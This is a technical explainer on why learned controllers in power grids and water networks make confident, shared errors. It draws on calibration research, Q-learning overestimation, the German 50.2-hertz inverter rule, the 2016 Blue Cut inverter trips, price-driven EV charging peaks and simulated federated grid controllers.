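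A hand-tuned controller can hit the limit too. With the constant used earlier, 20 percentage points of pump speed per metre, a faulty sensor that shows the tank four metres low adds 80 points. But the engineer knows the direction in advance, because a low reading always increases pump speed. In a learned policy, the slope outside the range of the training data is a by-product of fitting that data, and training doesn't determine its sign. A policy trained on levels within half a metre of the target could slow the pump when the tank is two metres low.

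### Familiar readings, changed conditions

A model can also be confidently wrong about readings that look ordinary. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, 2026) explains how this happens to classifiers that predict whether a grid would survive a fault. The classifier reads voltages and power flows from before the fault, but the outcome also depends on where the fault occurs, how long it lasts and which lines remain afterwards. A classifier trained on one fault and one grid layout treats those three factors as fixed.

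If the layout changes, the same voltages can lead to a different outcome, which statisticians call concept shift. The classifier still returns the same answer with the same score. Arowolo and colleagues note that its error then has no upper bound, and that the old data can't be used to locate the new boundary between stable and unstable. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the change unless it also tracked the layout.

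### Overestimated action values

Reinforcement learning has a further source of misplaced confidence. Many of its algorithms estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it. Q-learning, a standard method, repeatedly moves each estimate towards this target:

target = reward now + γ × (highest estimated value among the next actions)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

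Taking the highest estimate creates an upward bias. Suppose five pump settings are all truly worth 10, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the five averages about 11.2. With ten settings, it averages about 11.5. The algorithm then uses the inflated figure in the training target for the previous step, which can make the overestimate grow, as *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) describes.

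*ADDQ* (2025) shows that in a simple decision problem with k actions, noise of standard deviation σ and n rounds of training, the expected overestimate is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n. This minimum shrinks with more training and grows with noisier rewards or more actions. According to *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Thrun and Schwartz showed in 1993 that an algorithm that overestimates values by γc, where γ is the discount factor, fails to learn the best policy when γ is greater than 1/(1 + c). With γ at 0.99, a common choice, this happens once c exceeds about 0.01.

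The danger is greater for a controller trained only on past records. Plant operators never try some actions, so the records contain no evidence about them, and the network has to extrapolate their values. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) explains that choosing the action with the highest estimated value then tends to favour actions the network has overestimated, and that small data sets make this worse. A controller learning in a simulator would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but one learning from records gets no such correction until it runs on the real plant.

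A common remedy for overestimation, clipped double Q-learning, trains two value estimates and uses the lower one. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the result as deliberately too pessimistic. A controller that undervalues a good action may avoid it. In simulations with many possible actions, *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) found that an earlier double method underestimated values, while most of the alternatives overestimated them. Taking the lower estimate also helps less when both estimates come from the same data and make the same mistake. Some methods, including basic imitation learning, avoid these problems because they don't estimate values.

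### Drift caused by the controller's own actions

A controller's actions change what it measures next, so one bad action can move the system to a state that is rare in the training data, where the next action is likely to be worse. Controllers trained by imitation learning are especially prone to this because they learn from skilled operators, who keep a tank's level near its target and so leave few recorded examples of how to recover from a level far below it.

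Suppose a pump policy makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and gets one in 1,000 wrong while the tank is in familiar states. If the tank recovers after each mistake, the policy averages about 0.3 bad decisions a day. If the first mistake instead puts the tank in a state that the policy mishandles for the rest of the day, the average rises to about 38. Real systems fall between these extremes, and feedback often helps. For example, a sound policy pumps less when the tank is slightly overfull.

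*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of drift in a small camera-guided car on an indoor track. The researchers disturbed the car's steering and throttle commands or delayed its processing. Neither fault altered the camera images directly, but the car strayed until its view of the track no longer resembled the training images. Because the researchers injected the faults, the experiment shows how drift develops but not how often a policy causes it. It also suggests that a monitor can eventually detect drift, though perhaps only once the car is already off course.

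### Calibration under distribution shift

Concern about overconfident networks grew after Guo and colleagues tested image and text classifiers in 2017. A 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 16.5%, while a much smaller, older network had one of 4.9%. They suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still improve its score on those examples by raising its confidence. The test examples were new but of the same kind as the training data.

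*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when the data change by applying 16 types of distortion, such as blur, to photographs at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method was used to estimate uncertainty. Good calibration on ordinary photographs did not usually carry over to distorted ones.

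*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models stayed far better calibrated than older ones under severe distortion. On some difficult real images, their calibration error was lower than on familiar ones. This can happen if a model is underconfident on familiar images and its accuracy on harder ones drops closer to its stated confidence. A buyer therefore can't predict from a model's age and size alone whether it will be overconfident or underconfident.

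*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an electrical load forecaster that was clearly overconfident. The forecaster, built from decision trees, used power records from a 448-processor AI cluster, where the weekly average number of processors in use rose from about 250 to 350 in mid-May 2021. The training data, from March to June, included both levels, but the test months, August and September, had only the higher one. The forecaster's 90% ranges covered 82% of outcomes up to an hour ahead, 74% up to four hours ahead and only 63% up to a day ahead.

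Although the tree model's training data included the higher level, its day-ahead ranges averaged 5.4 kilowatts wide, half the width of those from a neural network that used the previous 24 hours of data as input. The neural network's ranges covered 88% of outcomes. Access to recent data may therefore matter as much as the type of model. However, this result comes from one cluster, which is a small and unusual load with little of a town's daily cycle in demand.

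Other forecasting studies also report overconfident models. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested forecasters on hourly records from electricity transformers. One forecaster's 95% ranges covered only 80% of outcomes even when the data had not shifted. When the data did shift, the original models often kept their ranges narrow and missed far more outcomes than they should have. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) describes severe loss of calibration in extreme weather as a well-known problem in load forecasting.

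Evidence on grid stability mostly concerns accuracy rather than calibration, and the results are mixed. In *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026), a classifier was right on 93% and 92% of cases from two test grids it had trained on, but only 68% from a third for which it had no training labels. It caught essentially every unstable case on the third grid, but only because it predicted instability almost everywhere. Such false alarms are not necessarily safe, because a fleet of controllers that acted on them could disconnect load or generation for no reason. By contrast, *LLaTSA* (2026) reports a model that still caught over 94% of unstable cases when there were more simultaneous outages, or a different share of renewable power, than in training.

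Mao and colleagues trained a network to estimate from a single camera image whether a car would stay close enough to its line. They then tested it in darkness, with blurred images and with the two control faults. Its calibration error was 27% on average and 37% in darkness. Its confidence barely distinguished these runs from normal ones, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A small car on a 20-metre track is very different from a robotaxi, but this is one of the few cases in which researchers measured calibration on a physical vehicle while its controller was running.

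### Corrections and where they fail

The simplest correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling. An engineer divides all of a classifier's scores by one number, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence without changing any answer. The engineer chooses the temperature using examples held back from training, so it corrects confidence for conditions like those in the examples.

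The table compares this with other corrections. The results come from Guo and colleagues for ordinary photographs, Ovadia and colleagues for distorted photographs, Mao and colleagues for the model car, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) for the satellite. The figure for distorted photographs is the upper quartile, so a quarter of the tests had a larger error.

| Correction | Test conditions | ECE before | ECE after |
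|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Ordinary photographs | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| Temperature scaling | Distorted photographs | 28.8% | 18.0% |
| Temperature scaling | Model car with four kinds of fault | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Temperature scaling | Satellite images under cloud | 40.0% | 40.3% |
| Bayesian last layer | Distorted photographs | 28.8% | 27.5% |
| Average of ten networks | Distorted photographs | 28.8% | 11.0% |
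| Temperature that rises with unfamiliarity | Model car with four kinds of fault | 27.4% | 11.6% |

Temperature scaling works very well on familiar data but much less well after a shift, when it can even do harm. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) notes that graph networks, which suit grids because they follow the layout of connections, are often underconfident on familiar data. The temperature that corrects this raises confidence, which is the wrong direction if a shift then makes the network less accurate. A more flexible correction has the same weakness. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 test by Kuzucu in which a fitted curve cut an object detector's calibration error in fog from 18.5 to 10.0. More than half the error remained, and the result came with no guarantee for other conditions.

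A Bayesian last layer deals directly with the extrapolation problem. Instead of one fixed set of weights in the network's final layer, it uses a range of plausible weights. Far from the data, these plausible weights disagree more and more about the score. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that for two categories this keeps confidence below a limit that is less than 1. They approximate the confidence by putting this number through the usual function for two categories:

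adjusted score gap = m / √(1 + πs²/8)

Here m is the average score gap and s is its standard deviation across the plausible weights. In the earlier example, m was 0.4α. If s is 0.3α, both grow in proportion to α, so the confidence never exceeds about 89%, compared with 99.97% for the original network at α = 20. At α = 1, both confidences are about 60%.

The limit on confidence can still be high, and widening the range of weights to lower it also reduces confidence on familiar data. The proof concerns inputs very far from the training data, while many real shifts are moderate. That may be why the Bayesian last layer in the table barely helped with distorted photographs, although it used a different approximation method. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a last layer based on Gaussian processes, another way of representing uncertainty, did better, roughly halving overconfidence under heavy cloud.

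Training on outliers makes a network less confident about examples that belong to none of its categories. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and rewarded the network for spreading its confidence equally across all ten categories on those images. They also trained on the variation of each noise image that produced the most confidence. Average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible, with no loss of accuracy. On photographs of house numbers it fell from 80% to 26%, but on everyday photographs from other categories, which looked much more like the training images, it stayed at 76%. For a pump controller, similar training might help with nonsensical readings from a broken sensor but not with a summer slightly hotter than any on record.

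None of these methods can fix concept shift, because they adjust confidence according to the input, which looks the same as before. Fixing it requires new information about outcomes. Yao and colleagues continually corrected the tree model's ranges using its errors from the previous 14 days, which raised day-ahead coverage from 63% to 87%. The same correction widened the ranges of the neural network, which was already adequate, with almost no gain in coverage. It would also lag behind a sudden change, and it can't account for failures that haven't happened yet. When engineers know what has changed, they can simulate it. Arowolo and colleagues found that ten simulated examples of a new fault could restore much of a stability classifier's accuracy.

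Most of these corrections also work by adjusting a score or range, and a policy that outputs only an action produces neither. Such a policy needs a separate model to estimate whether its action is safe, like the one Mao and colleagues added, and that model can also be confidently wrong.

### Comparison with conventional controllers

Conventional controllers also rarely indicate uncertainty. A hand-tuned pump rule returns a speed for any sensor reading, even an absurd one, and a relay trips when the current crosses its threshold. But engineers can calculate in advance the largest command the pump rule will give over the sensor's full range, and they can show that the tank level will settle near its target if the pipes and pump behave as assumed.

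Engineers can sometimes check a learned policy with two or three inputs by computing its action at closely spaced points across the whole input range and looking for unexpected results. With 100 inputs, there are far too many combinations to do this. For larger networks, verification software can calculate guaranteed limits on the output over a chosen range of inputs. Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, used such software on a network that estimates grid stability, allowing for measurement errors and fluctuating renewable power, and adjusted the grid's safety margin to match. Such guarantees apply to the network's output and don't show that the network describes the real grid correctly.

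Analysis of a conventional controller also depends on assumptions about what the sensors report and how the software processes it. In 2016, solar inverters in California misread the grid's frequency and shut down. The error was shared and confident, but it involved no machine learning.

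## Shared errors in power grids

The solar inverters that shut down in California in 2016 were measuring frequency, which all devices on a power grid share. Grids store very little electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. If generation falls short, the spinning generators slow slightly and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 hertz in Europe or 60 in North America. If generation exceeds demand, the frequency rises. The reading is nearly the same in Lisbon and Warsaw, so any inverter can tell from it, without a data connection, whether the whole grid is short of power.

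### The frequency loop

Devices that react to grid frequency also change it, whereas a wrong forecast does not change the weather. When a million inverters cut their output because the frequency is high, the frequency falls, and all of them measure the new value.

A simplified form of the equation for spinning generators gives the speed of the change:

rate of change of frequency = f₀ × (generation − demand) / (2 × H × S)

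Here f₀ is the normal frequency, S is the combined capacity of the spinning generators, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotation could supply that capacity. If S is 150,000 MW and H is 4 seconds, a sudden shortage of 3,000 MW in a 50-hertz grid initially lowers the frequency by about 0.13 hertz per second, and a shortage of 9,000 MW lowers it by about 0.38 hertz per second.

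A short circuit on one line can grow into a large loss of power in five steps:

1. Relays disconnect the faulty line, usually within a tenth of a second. Until they do, the voltage dips and its waveform distorts over a wide area.
2. Inverters across that area measure the disturbance. Those with the same settings tend to respond in the same way, and some stop supplying power.
3. Demand now exceeds generation, so the frequency falls across the whole grid, including places far from the fault.
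4. Reserve generators and batteries raise their output automatically within seconds, which stops the fall. Operators then use further reserve to bring the frequency back to normal over several minutes.
5. If the loss exceeds the reserve, the frequency keeps falling. Relays start to cut off customers, and generators with low-frequency limits may disconnect too, which deepens the shortage.

The continental European grid is designed to survive the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, roughly the output of two or three large power stations. A fleet of small devices can lose more than that at once, even if its average loss is low, as the variance formula showed.

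### Germany's 50.2-hertz threshold

Rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required small generators in Germany, including rooftop solar panels, to disconnect immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Disconnecting made sense for each generator because a high frequency means a surplus of power, and solar panels supplied very little of Germany's electricity at the time. By 2012 the country had about 31,000 MW of solar panels. Michael Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys wrote that up to 14,000 MW could disconnect at once in the worst case. The German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services* gives about 9,000 MW, which is three times the reserve.

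Suppose a surplus of 1,000 MW pushes the frequency up to 50.2 hertz on a sunny day. Disconnecting 1,000 MW of solar power would restore the balance. If the inverters disconnect 9,000 MW instead, the surplus becomes a shortage of 8,000 MW. The 3,000 MW of reserve leaves 5,000 MW uncovered, and the frequency falls towards a second shared threshold at 49.5 hertz. BMWi reports that wind farms, small hydroelectric plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27,000 MW were set to disconnect at that frequency, which would make the shortage worse.

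The mass disconnection never happened, so the evidence for it comes from engineering studies. But the trigger was realistic. According to Döring, the frequency in Germany reached 50.2 hertz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European grid failure in 2006, when the country had far less solar capacity. The inverters were conventional devices with a fixed threshold. They would have responded together because they shared a flawed rule, but they would have measured the frequency correctly and applied the rule as designed, so this was not a case of confident error by the devices.

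Germany changed the rule for new solar plants in 2011 and ordered a refit of existing ones in July 2012. The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) by FNN, the German forum that writes technical rules for grids, had recommended two remedies. The better one was for each inverter to reduce its output gradually as the frequency rises. Where this was impractical, installers would give different types of inverter different thresholds, which they could set from 50.25 to 51 hertz.

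In the example above, the inverters could be divided into eight equal groups of 1,125 MW that measure the same frequency but disconnect at different thresholds, from 50.3 to 51 hertz. The first group to disconnect would turn the surplus of 1,000 MW into a shortage of only 125 MW, and the frequency would stop rising before it reached the second threshold.

The refit was slow because someone had to visit most of the sites. FNN counted about 315,000 solar plants that needed it, expected installers to manage 8,500 to 11,000 a month, and estimated the cost at €65–175 million. *System Stability Regulation*, a page by the German transmission operators, lists 193,717 converted inverters by the end of September 2013. According to a fact check by the trade magazine pv Europe, the older plants covered by the order now disconnect at different frequencies, and newer ones reduce their output continuously.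 Plants of 10 kilowatts or less, such as those on single-family homes, were exempt, so the refit reduced but did not eliminate the block of plants that could disconnect together.

### The Blue Cut fire

In the German case the response would have been wrong despite a correct reading, but in California the reading itself was wrong. On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire caused 15 short circuits on high-voltage lines in the south of the state. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, found in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) that four of them led to a loss of solar power. The largest loss, at 11:45 a.m., was 1,178 MW. The solar plants' inverters stopped supplying power in response to what they measured, although the short circuit had not cut off any of the plants.

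About 700 MW of the loss came from a false frequency reading. An inverter tracks the grid's voltage wave with a control program called a phase-locked loop, which also calculates the frequency. A short circuit can shift the wave abruptly, and over a few milliseconds such a shift is hard to distinguish from a change in frequency. The inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz or below. When manufacturers later played recordings of the fault into their inverters, one inverter model calculated a frequency close to 57 hertz, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz.

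The reading was also physically implausible. The fault lasted 42 milliseconds, and a fall from 60 to 57 hertz in that time is a rate of about 72 hertz per second. With H at 4 seconds, the formula above gives a shortage almost ten times the capacity of every generator running on the grid. A check on how fast the frequency can change would have rejected the reading, but the inverters disconnected without one. Their disconnection helped cause a real but much smaller fall in frequency.

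The cause of this shared, confident error by conventional inverters extended beyond one model's software to a misreading of NERC's own standard. A table of frequency limits in the standard listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 hertz. The table was meant to show when generators were allowed to disconnect, but many manufacturers thought it showed when generators had to.

Another 450 MW or so disappeared for a different reason. When the voltage fell below 90% of normal, many inverters paused their output, as their settings told them to, and then took about two minutes to return to full power. These inverters responded together but had not misread anything. A further 100 MW or so shut down because of a protective function on the solar panels' side of the inverter, for reasons that the manufacturers had not yet established. (The estimates are rounded and add up to slightly more than the total.)

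The western grid had enough reserve, and the frequency returned to normal in about seven minutes. But investigators found in simulations that a single fault could lower the voltage enough to pause about 7,200 MW of inverters, six times the loss that day. They concluded that paused inverters should return to full power within five seconds. The remedy for the false readings was to make inverters wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency, well after the distortion from a fault has ended.

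### Faults that the first repair left

The frequency repair worked when another wildfire caused two short circuits near Los Angeles, two minutes apart, in October 2017. No inverter disconnected because of a frequency reading, but the grid still lost 682 MW of solar power after the first short circuit and 937 MW after the second. NERC and WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, describe the losses in their *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018).

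Most of the inverters that disconnected this time had reacted to voltage spikes lasting less than one cycle of the current. They compared an unfiltered, instantaneous reading with the limits in the standard, and many manufacturers had made the same mistake as in 2016, treating the edge of the permitted range as a point where inverters must disconnect. The first repair had corrected this only for frequency. Other inverters paused at low voltage as before, and at some plants a separate controller slowed their return by limiting how fast the whole plant could raise its output. One manufacturer's inverters stayed off for an average of 81 minutes because they needed a manual reset.

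Large shared losses were still occurring in 2024. *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (CAISO, NERC and WECC, 2025) describes four losses between March and June of that year, of 1,046, 532, 698 and 934 MW. Between 8 and 37 generating units or plants cut their output each time. The May 20 event happened after dark and mostly involved wind farms and batteries, so the problem was no longer specific to solar plants.

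In one of the four events, owners had changed their inverters' settings to keep them running through faults, but a firmware update restored the old settings and the fault shut the inverters down. CAISO, NERC and WECC recommend that owners find out what each update changes and approve it before it is installed. Owners had also left many inverters more sensitive than they needed to be. In a NERC survey reported in 2023, fewer than a third of the reported settings used the full range of voltage and frequency that the equipment could tolerate. One manufacturer had said it would update only the plants that asked.

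In July 2025, almost nine years after the Blue Cut fire, the US energy regulator approved mandatory limits on when inverters may disconnect. The inverters involved in that event followed written settings and recorded fault codes, so investigators could find the 57-hertz threshold and add a delay. A learned controller may have no such setting to correct, and retraining it to remove one response could change others.

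### Chargers and heat pumps that follow one price

Flexible demand can cause the same kind of trouble as generation. A car charger or a heat pump can often wait a few hours for cheap electricity, and many electricity retailers now offer prices that change during the day. If every device picks the cheapest quarter of an hour, they all run at once. They usually reach the limit of the local transformer, which supplies a village or a few streets, before they exhaust the reserve of the whole grid.

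In *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026) simulated a rural German network with 99 connected homes and small businesses. About 30% of them had an electric car, 30% a heat pump and 30% solar panels. The schedulers were linear programs, a standard type of optimiser, rather than learned models. Each minimised its own device's electricity cost over a week, with perfect knowledge of future prices. The table shows the results for a winter week.

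| How the cars and heat pumps run | Highest load on the transformer | Hours overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| No cars or heat pumps | 37.9% | 0 |
| Each car starts at its own random time | 78.5% | 0 |
| All cars start at 6 p.m., or on arrival if later | 137.6% | 4.25 |
| Each device minimises its own cost | 253.2% | 7 |
| One scheduler minimises total cost within the transformer's limit | 102.4% | 12.75 |
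| One scheduler minimises the highest load | 37.9% | 0 |

The cheap period lasted several hours, but the optimisers all ranked the quarter-hours in the same order and ran at full power in the cheapest ones instead of spreading the load. The voltage at the far end of the longest line dropped below its legal minimum. Varying the heat pumps' sizes and efficiencies lowered the peak by only 1–3%, since every device still followed the same price. Each optimiser correctly found the cheapest plan for its household, but its calculation did not include the transformer.

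Random start times for the cars kept the load within the limit, though the simulation tested only one set of random times (see the section on redundancy for more on random delays). Changing the price signal worked less well. With a real German grid fee that is lower between midnight and 6 a.m., the highest load of the week occurred in those hours in 99 of 104 weeks, compared with 53 without the fee, and was still at least 90% as high as without it. Only the scheduler that minimised the highest load removed every overload caused by demand.

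The simulation behind these figures, like most of its kind, assumes that the number of cars responding to the price does not affect it. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) disputes this assumption. It is reasonable for one car but not for millions, because their charging adds demand in the cheapest hours and raises the price. Like frequency, the price is then a shared reading that the devices change by acting on it, and the change spreads their charging over more hours.

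Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of them with a price-following car, and assumed that 190,000 other neighbourhoods were doing the same. Hirth measured the average load in the busiest 1% of hours, adjusted for the extra electricity the cars use. This load rose by 260% with fixed prices, but by only 5% when prices responded to the cars (about 25% without the adjustment). The simulated cars could also sell power back to the grid, and the study added no price-following heat pumps, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table.

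The price protects the local transformer only if the neighbourhood resembles the rest of the country. When Hirth concentrated the cars in a quarter of the neighbourhoods, the local peak rose by about three quarters even with responsive prices. Hirth also assumes that electricity retailers correctly predict how their customers' cars will respond, but notes anecdotal evidence that retailers today do not. If they underestimate the response, cars may start charging before the price has risen enough to discourage it.

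Field evidence is less reassuring than Hirth's main result. Five of the six field studies in the paper's review found that cars charging according to price created a new local peak. Most of them tested tariffs with fixed cheap periods, and there were too few cars to affect national prices. The studies are therefore good evidence that a price can synchronise devices, but weak evidence of what would happen with millions of cars. A peak of 250% looks too pessimistic as a national forecast but plausible for a street that adopts these devices early. A scheduler trained only to lower one household's bill would also be rewarded for using the cheapest hours.

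### Learned controllers in simulated grids

The evidence on shared errors in learned grid controllers comes from simulation. Two studies from one laboratory at Texas A&M University are especially relevant because they deliberately give controllers a common policy through federated learning. The controller at each generator trains on its own data, a server combines the resulting weights into one policy, and every generator receives a copy. The generators don't have to share their data, but controllers running the same policy can make the same mistakes.

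Both studies use a standard ten-generator model of the New England grid. After a short circuit, some generators speed up and others slow down, and they can fall out of step within seconds. A battery beside each generator can counter this by absorbing or supplying power, and the policy sets the amount.

In *Inertia-Informed Federated Learning Control Framework for Distributed Smart Grid Resilience*, Shahbaz, Al-Refai and Hammad (2026) trained a policy to imitate a central controller that receives measurements from the whole grid. The learned policy receives only the measurements at its own generator. They trained it on one fault, installed it at nine of the ten generators and tested it on four other faults. The table gives the generators' average settling time in seconds.

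| Fault | Central controller | Hand-written local controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 11.5 | 87.9 | 8.7 |
| F3 | 14.9 | Failed | Failed |
| F4 | 8.7 | Failed | 2.9 |
| F5 | 12.5 | 75.8 | 38.9 |

The learned policy stabilised three of the four unseen faults, one more than the hand-written local controller, and was faster than the central controller on two. To find out why it failed on F3, Shahbaz and colleagues trained five versions of the shared policy, each on a different fault, and tested them all on F3. Every version failed, including the one trained on F3.

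They also measured how often each controller pushed power the wrong way, for example by supplying power when its generator was already speeding up. A controller acting at random would do so about half the time. In the four versions trained on other faults, the controllers at the two generators nearest F3 did so 60–80% of the time. The policy outputs only a power command, with no measure of confidence. The copies made this mistake at different rates because their measurements differed, but the worst errors occurred where the disturbance was strongest.

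Missing information is probably part of the cause. Shahbaz and colleagues point out that two different faults can produce identical measurements at one generator while requiring different actions, which is the problem of familiar readings in changed conditions described in the previous section. They added the rate of change of frequency as an input, but this only partly solves the problem. The hand-written local controller also failed on F3, while the central controller, which has measurements from every generator, succeeded. F3 is therefore hard for any controller with only local measurements, and the failure is weak evidence that learning itself was to blame.

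The researchers' explanation is that the server gave too little weight to the generators near F3. It weighted each generator by its inertia, its resistance to changes in speed, so the two nearest contributed only 21.6% of the shared policy. When the researchers trained on F3, those two no longer performed worst, which supports this explanation. But it can't be complete, because the generators close to F4 and F5 contributed even less, 12.2% and 10.7%, and the policy stabilised both.

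Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) report much better results on the same grid model in *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*. They trained their controllers by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for stabilising the grid rather than for copying another controller. They used five faults in training and tested the controllers on those and three new ones, each with three different delays before the faulty line was disconnected. The controllers stabilised the grid in all 24 trials, including the nine with new faults, and took 12 seconds on average. The central controller averaged 43 seconds, and the hand-written local controller failed every time.

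One of the training faults, also called F3, appears to be the one that defeated the imitating policies, since it is at the same point in the network. It was also the hardest for the new controllers, which took 31 seconds to stabilise it. These controllers had several advantages. Each also received the frequency of the two generators most strongly connected to its own, training included extra practice on F3, and after each round of averaging the controllers trained separately to suit their own generators. This separate training also makes the copies less alike. Al-Refai and colleagues did not test the changes one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

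Using neighbours' readings also means that each controller would need a working data link and, in practice, correct information about which line had disconnected, because the system chooses the two most important neighbours from the layout of the grid after the fault. The study left delayed, lost and corrupted data for later work. Every fault in both studies was the same severe type of short circuit, so "unseen" meant a new location rather than a new kind of event. Learned agents that reroute power by switching lines fail in their own ways, which the section on testing describes. The section on fallback controllers covers some controllers that have a mathematical guarantee of stability.

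### Microgrids that depend on one forecast

Different programs can also fail together because they share a forecast, as described earlier, or rely on one another's outputs. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) examines this risk in microgrids, small local networks that can disconnect from the main grid and run alone. It reviews research published between 2015 and July 2022 on using AI for three essential tasks: forecasting demand and supply, detecting faults, and managing energy. Most of these designs existed only as simulations or experiments, so the paper identifies ways a microgrid could fail, not actual failures.

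The short-term demand forecast is the most obvious common dependency. Several other functions use it, including the energy manager that decides when to charge batteries and which customers to cut off in a shortage. The forecasts usually come from neural networks, whose confidence estimates Gazos and colleagues consider unreliable. A forecast that is too low, with no indication of high uncertainty, would make all these functions plan for too little demand. Microgrids have less time to recover from such a mistake because they have little inertia.

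AI can also make a microgrid safer. An accurate forecast gives operators time to act before a shortage, and a good fault detector can isolate a damaged part before the fault spreads. But a learned fault detector needs retraining when a new solar installation changes the network's layout, and each retraining can introduce a new error. A central detector may recognise more types of fault but respond too slowly for a small network. Gazos and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with simpler local devices that respond faster, although these make the system more complex.

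The main concern in one review of microgrid designs was how AI programs would work in combination. An energy manager depends on the forecaster and the fault detector, and both depend on the energy manager, so an error in one could return to it through the others. The designs mostly treated each task separately, and the review found no discussion of how an AI energy manager would interact with AI forecasting and fault detection in the same microgrid.

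## Shared errors in water networks

A town's water tanks can often make up for a bad forecast for hours, while a microgrid may have only seconds to respond to one. Stored water gives staff time to correct a mistake, but it also lets the mistake build up unseen. Controllers that share an error can therefore run down every tank in a city overnight without setting off an alarm.

### Storage and slow chemistry

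Errors take very different times to show, depending on the equipment. The times below are approximate.

| Equipment | What it controls | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps and valves in the pipes | Pressure and flow | Seconds to minutes |
| Pumps that fill tanks | Stored water | Hours |
| Chlorine dosing | Disinfectant left in the water at the tap | Hours to days |
| Aeration blowers at wastewater plants | Oxygen for the bacteria that break down sewage | Minutes for the oxygen, days for the bacteria |
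| Storm-water pumps and gates | Free space in sewers and basins | Minutes to hours, and only when it rains |

Chlorine is the hardest of these to correct because it decays on its way to the customer. A common approximation is:

concentration on arrival = concentration at the plant × e^(−kt)

Here t is the travel time in hours and k is the decay rate. Suppose k is 0.05 per hour, the farthest street is ten hours away, and the permitted range is 0.2 to 0.4 milligrams per litre. Water that leaves the plant at 0.4 arrives at 0.24. If a controller doses a quarter too little, the water leaves at 0.3, which is within the permitted range, but arrives at 0.18, which is below it. The first low reading comes ten hours after the mistake, and by then the pipes hold ten hours' worth of underdosed water. Raising the dose at the plant doesn't affect that water, although booster stations further along the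 pipes can add chlorine to it.

The delay also makes training harder. If a controller acts every five minutes, the effect of a dose reaches the farthest street 120 actions later, and the learning algorithm has to identify which earlier action caused it.

### A learned pump scheduler

Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems*, trained an early learned controller to set pump speeds from pressure readings. They avoided the problem of storage by giving it random demands, ignoring how demand changes over time, and penalising it for drawing on the tanks. It came within 2% of the best conventional optimiser's efficiency, but a policy trained this way can't learn to detect a slowly emptying tank.

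In *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks*, Islam, Yao and colleagues trained a policy that manages water storage. Their test network, D-Town, is a standard model of a small city's supply, with 11 pumps and seven tanks in five zones. They computed its flows with EPANET, a widely used water-network simulator. Every hour the policy receives the tank levels and the last six hours of demand and electricity prices, then switches each of the five pump groups on or off, which gives 32 possible actions. They trained it with a form of Q-learning designed to reduce overestimation of action values, and rewarded it for a weighted mix of low cost and safe tank levels.

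In a simulated week, the six tanks that the policy could affect were between 20% and 80% full only 76% of the time, with individual tanks ranging from 61% to 98%. Adding hand-written rules that could overrule the policy raised the overall figure to 85%, at a somewhat higher cost (see the section on fallback controllers). Islam and colleagues attribute the breaches to the randomness of learned policies. But a trained Q-network normally picks its highest-valued action every time, so the mixed reward may be a better explanation, since it lets savings on electricity offset a badly filled tank. A policy that breaches a limit for this reason gives no sign of uncertainty, because the action it chose has the highest estimated value.

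The published figures don't show whether the errors were shared. They could come from a network in which one or two tanks are usually out of range, or from one in which five tanks are out of range together for a sixth of the week. Shared errors are possible with this design because one of the 32 actions switches off every pump group at once. A faulty level sensor could also affect all five zones, since the policy uses every reading to choose every command. With ordinary level rules, a faulty sensor affects only the pumps that depend on it. *WaterAdmin* (2026) uses AI agents to control another simulated network but leaves the tank-related pumps to such rules.

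Islam and colleagues did not test sensor faults or a changed network, and left stress scenarios and more varied demand to future work. Their simulator also kept every tank between 10% and 90% full, so the test could not have shown a tank running dry or overflowing.

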